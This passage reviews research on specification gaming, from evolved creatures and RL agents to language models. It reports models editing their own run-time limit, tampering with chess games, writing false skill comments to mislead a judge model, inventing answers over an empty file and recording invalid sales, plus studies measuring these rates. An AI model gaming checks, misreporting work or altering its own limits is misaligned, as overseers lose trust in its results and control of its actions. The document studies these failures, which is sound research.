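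Few entries give the reward values, the discount factor or the length of training, which is the most serious gap for anyone who wants to learn from a case. Without these details, a reader can't compare returns, as one can for the wolf or the lander, and so can't tell whether the agent's behaviour was the best policy or a passing stage of learning.

The catalogues show that gaming can occur in many settings and does not depend on one algorithm. In 1994, Karl Sims's creatures evolved to fall over. In 2018, a reinforcement learning agent that could redesign its own body gave itself extremely long legs and reached its goal by falling forwards. Since different methods led to the same loophole 24 years apart, the most likely explanation is the score they shared.

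### Cases from language models

*AI Finds A Way* argues that foundation models, which learn from huge amounts of text, images or video, can "supercharge" the old failures. Its best evidence comes from NetHack, where researchers turned a language model's judgements of progress into a reward and trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon. The agent succeeded 40% of the time, which no earlier method had managed, but it did so without leaving the first level. It ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which made nearby monsters change their appearance at random. Eventually one looked like the Oracle, and the success check counted this as finding the Oracle. Weaker agents had not found this loophole.

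In a Minecraft experiment, OpenAI trained a model on videos of people playing, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make tools. By closing a menu at the right moment, the agent could make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it. The reward function counted the item, but the agent couldn't use it to make anything else. The trick was a local optimum, like the wolf's crash. A version of the model trained only on the opening minutes of human games avoided it because it could already craft the basic tools, which led to larger rewards later.

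Text alone can mislead a language model acting as a judge. The ACES project aimed to collect programming puzzles for every combination of skills. One model wrote the puzzles, and another labelled the skills each required. The first model began adding comments that falsely described its simple puzzles as needing advanced skills, and the second copied those descriptions into its labels. The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code.

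Language models that write and run programs can also change conditions that were fixed in the toy tasks. A CartPole agent can't alter its 500-step limit. The AI Scientist, a system that carries out machine learning experiments, had a two-hour limit per run. When an experiment took too long, the system changed the limit to four hours instead of making the code faster.

In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues reported that some language models, when told to win at chess against a strong program, tampered with the game instead of playing better moves. A similar exploit appeared in a 1997 student competition, described by Lehman and colleagues, in which programs played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One evolved player learned to place a piece very far away. Its opponents tried to store a board large enough to include the piece, ran out of memory, crashed and lost. That player arrived at its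 trick through many rounds of selection for winning, whereas the chess models had no such practice at the task and drew on what they had already learned about computers.

### Measuring how often models game a task

Researchers have begun to measure how often specification gaming happens instead of relying on anecdotes. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a language model can score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, the model has to complete a set of data-entry tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The checking program looks only for an answer in the right format, and the model has this information. Inventing an answer without mentioning the empty file counts as gaming. In another setting, the model can meet a sales quota only by recording invalid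 sales.

The leading models they tested, all from 2025, each gamed the task at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often and two Claude models least. To find out why, the researchers compared four pairs of models, each pair being a model before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve its reasoning. The later model gamed more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. If the earlier model gamed 20% of the time, for example, the later one would do so about 26% to 54% of the time.

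Some of the increase reflects ability. The earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat, just as Pan and colleagues' smaller networks never learned to increase their reward by stopping on the slip road. Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models compared gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three the difference was within the margin of error.

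A few of the measurements are debatable. Two settings compare how a model behaves in two situations and count a negative difference as zero, so random variation alone can give a positive rate to a model that treats both situations alike. In a third setting, the prompt states that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer. A model that picks that answer might be gaming the test, or it might be treating the statement as an instruction.

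EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that producing gaming through training was harder than expected. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, assembled about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of flaw in the programs that check the answers. It then used reinforcement learning to train models from the Qwen 3 family on them. The models learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. Some of the apparent exploits were honest but faulty answers that passed a weak test.

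EleutherAI next trained four models directly on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B were about equally able to find exploits, each succeeding about 35% of the time when asked to. GPT-OSS was readier to use them without being asked, doing so in about 25% of cases, compared with fewer than 5% for Qwen.

These findings are compatible with the higher rates after reasoning training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared finished models from companies with far more computing power, while EleutherAI used smaller models and shorter training. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the agent has already tried, so a model that rarely attempts an exploit learns it slowly, like a MountainCar agent that rarely reaches the flag. Telling the model to look for exploits solves this exploration problem.

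Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues substantially reduced gaming, but did not eliminate it, by telling models not to exploit particular features of a task or by letting them give up. Giving up was the problem in the wolf's case, but it helps here because several of the tasks have no honest solution. One programming task includes a test that expects a wrong answer, so a model that can't stop early must either fail or cheat.
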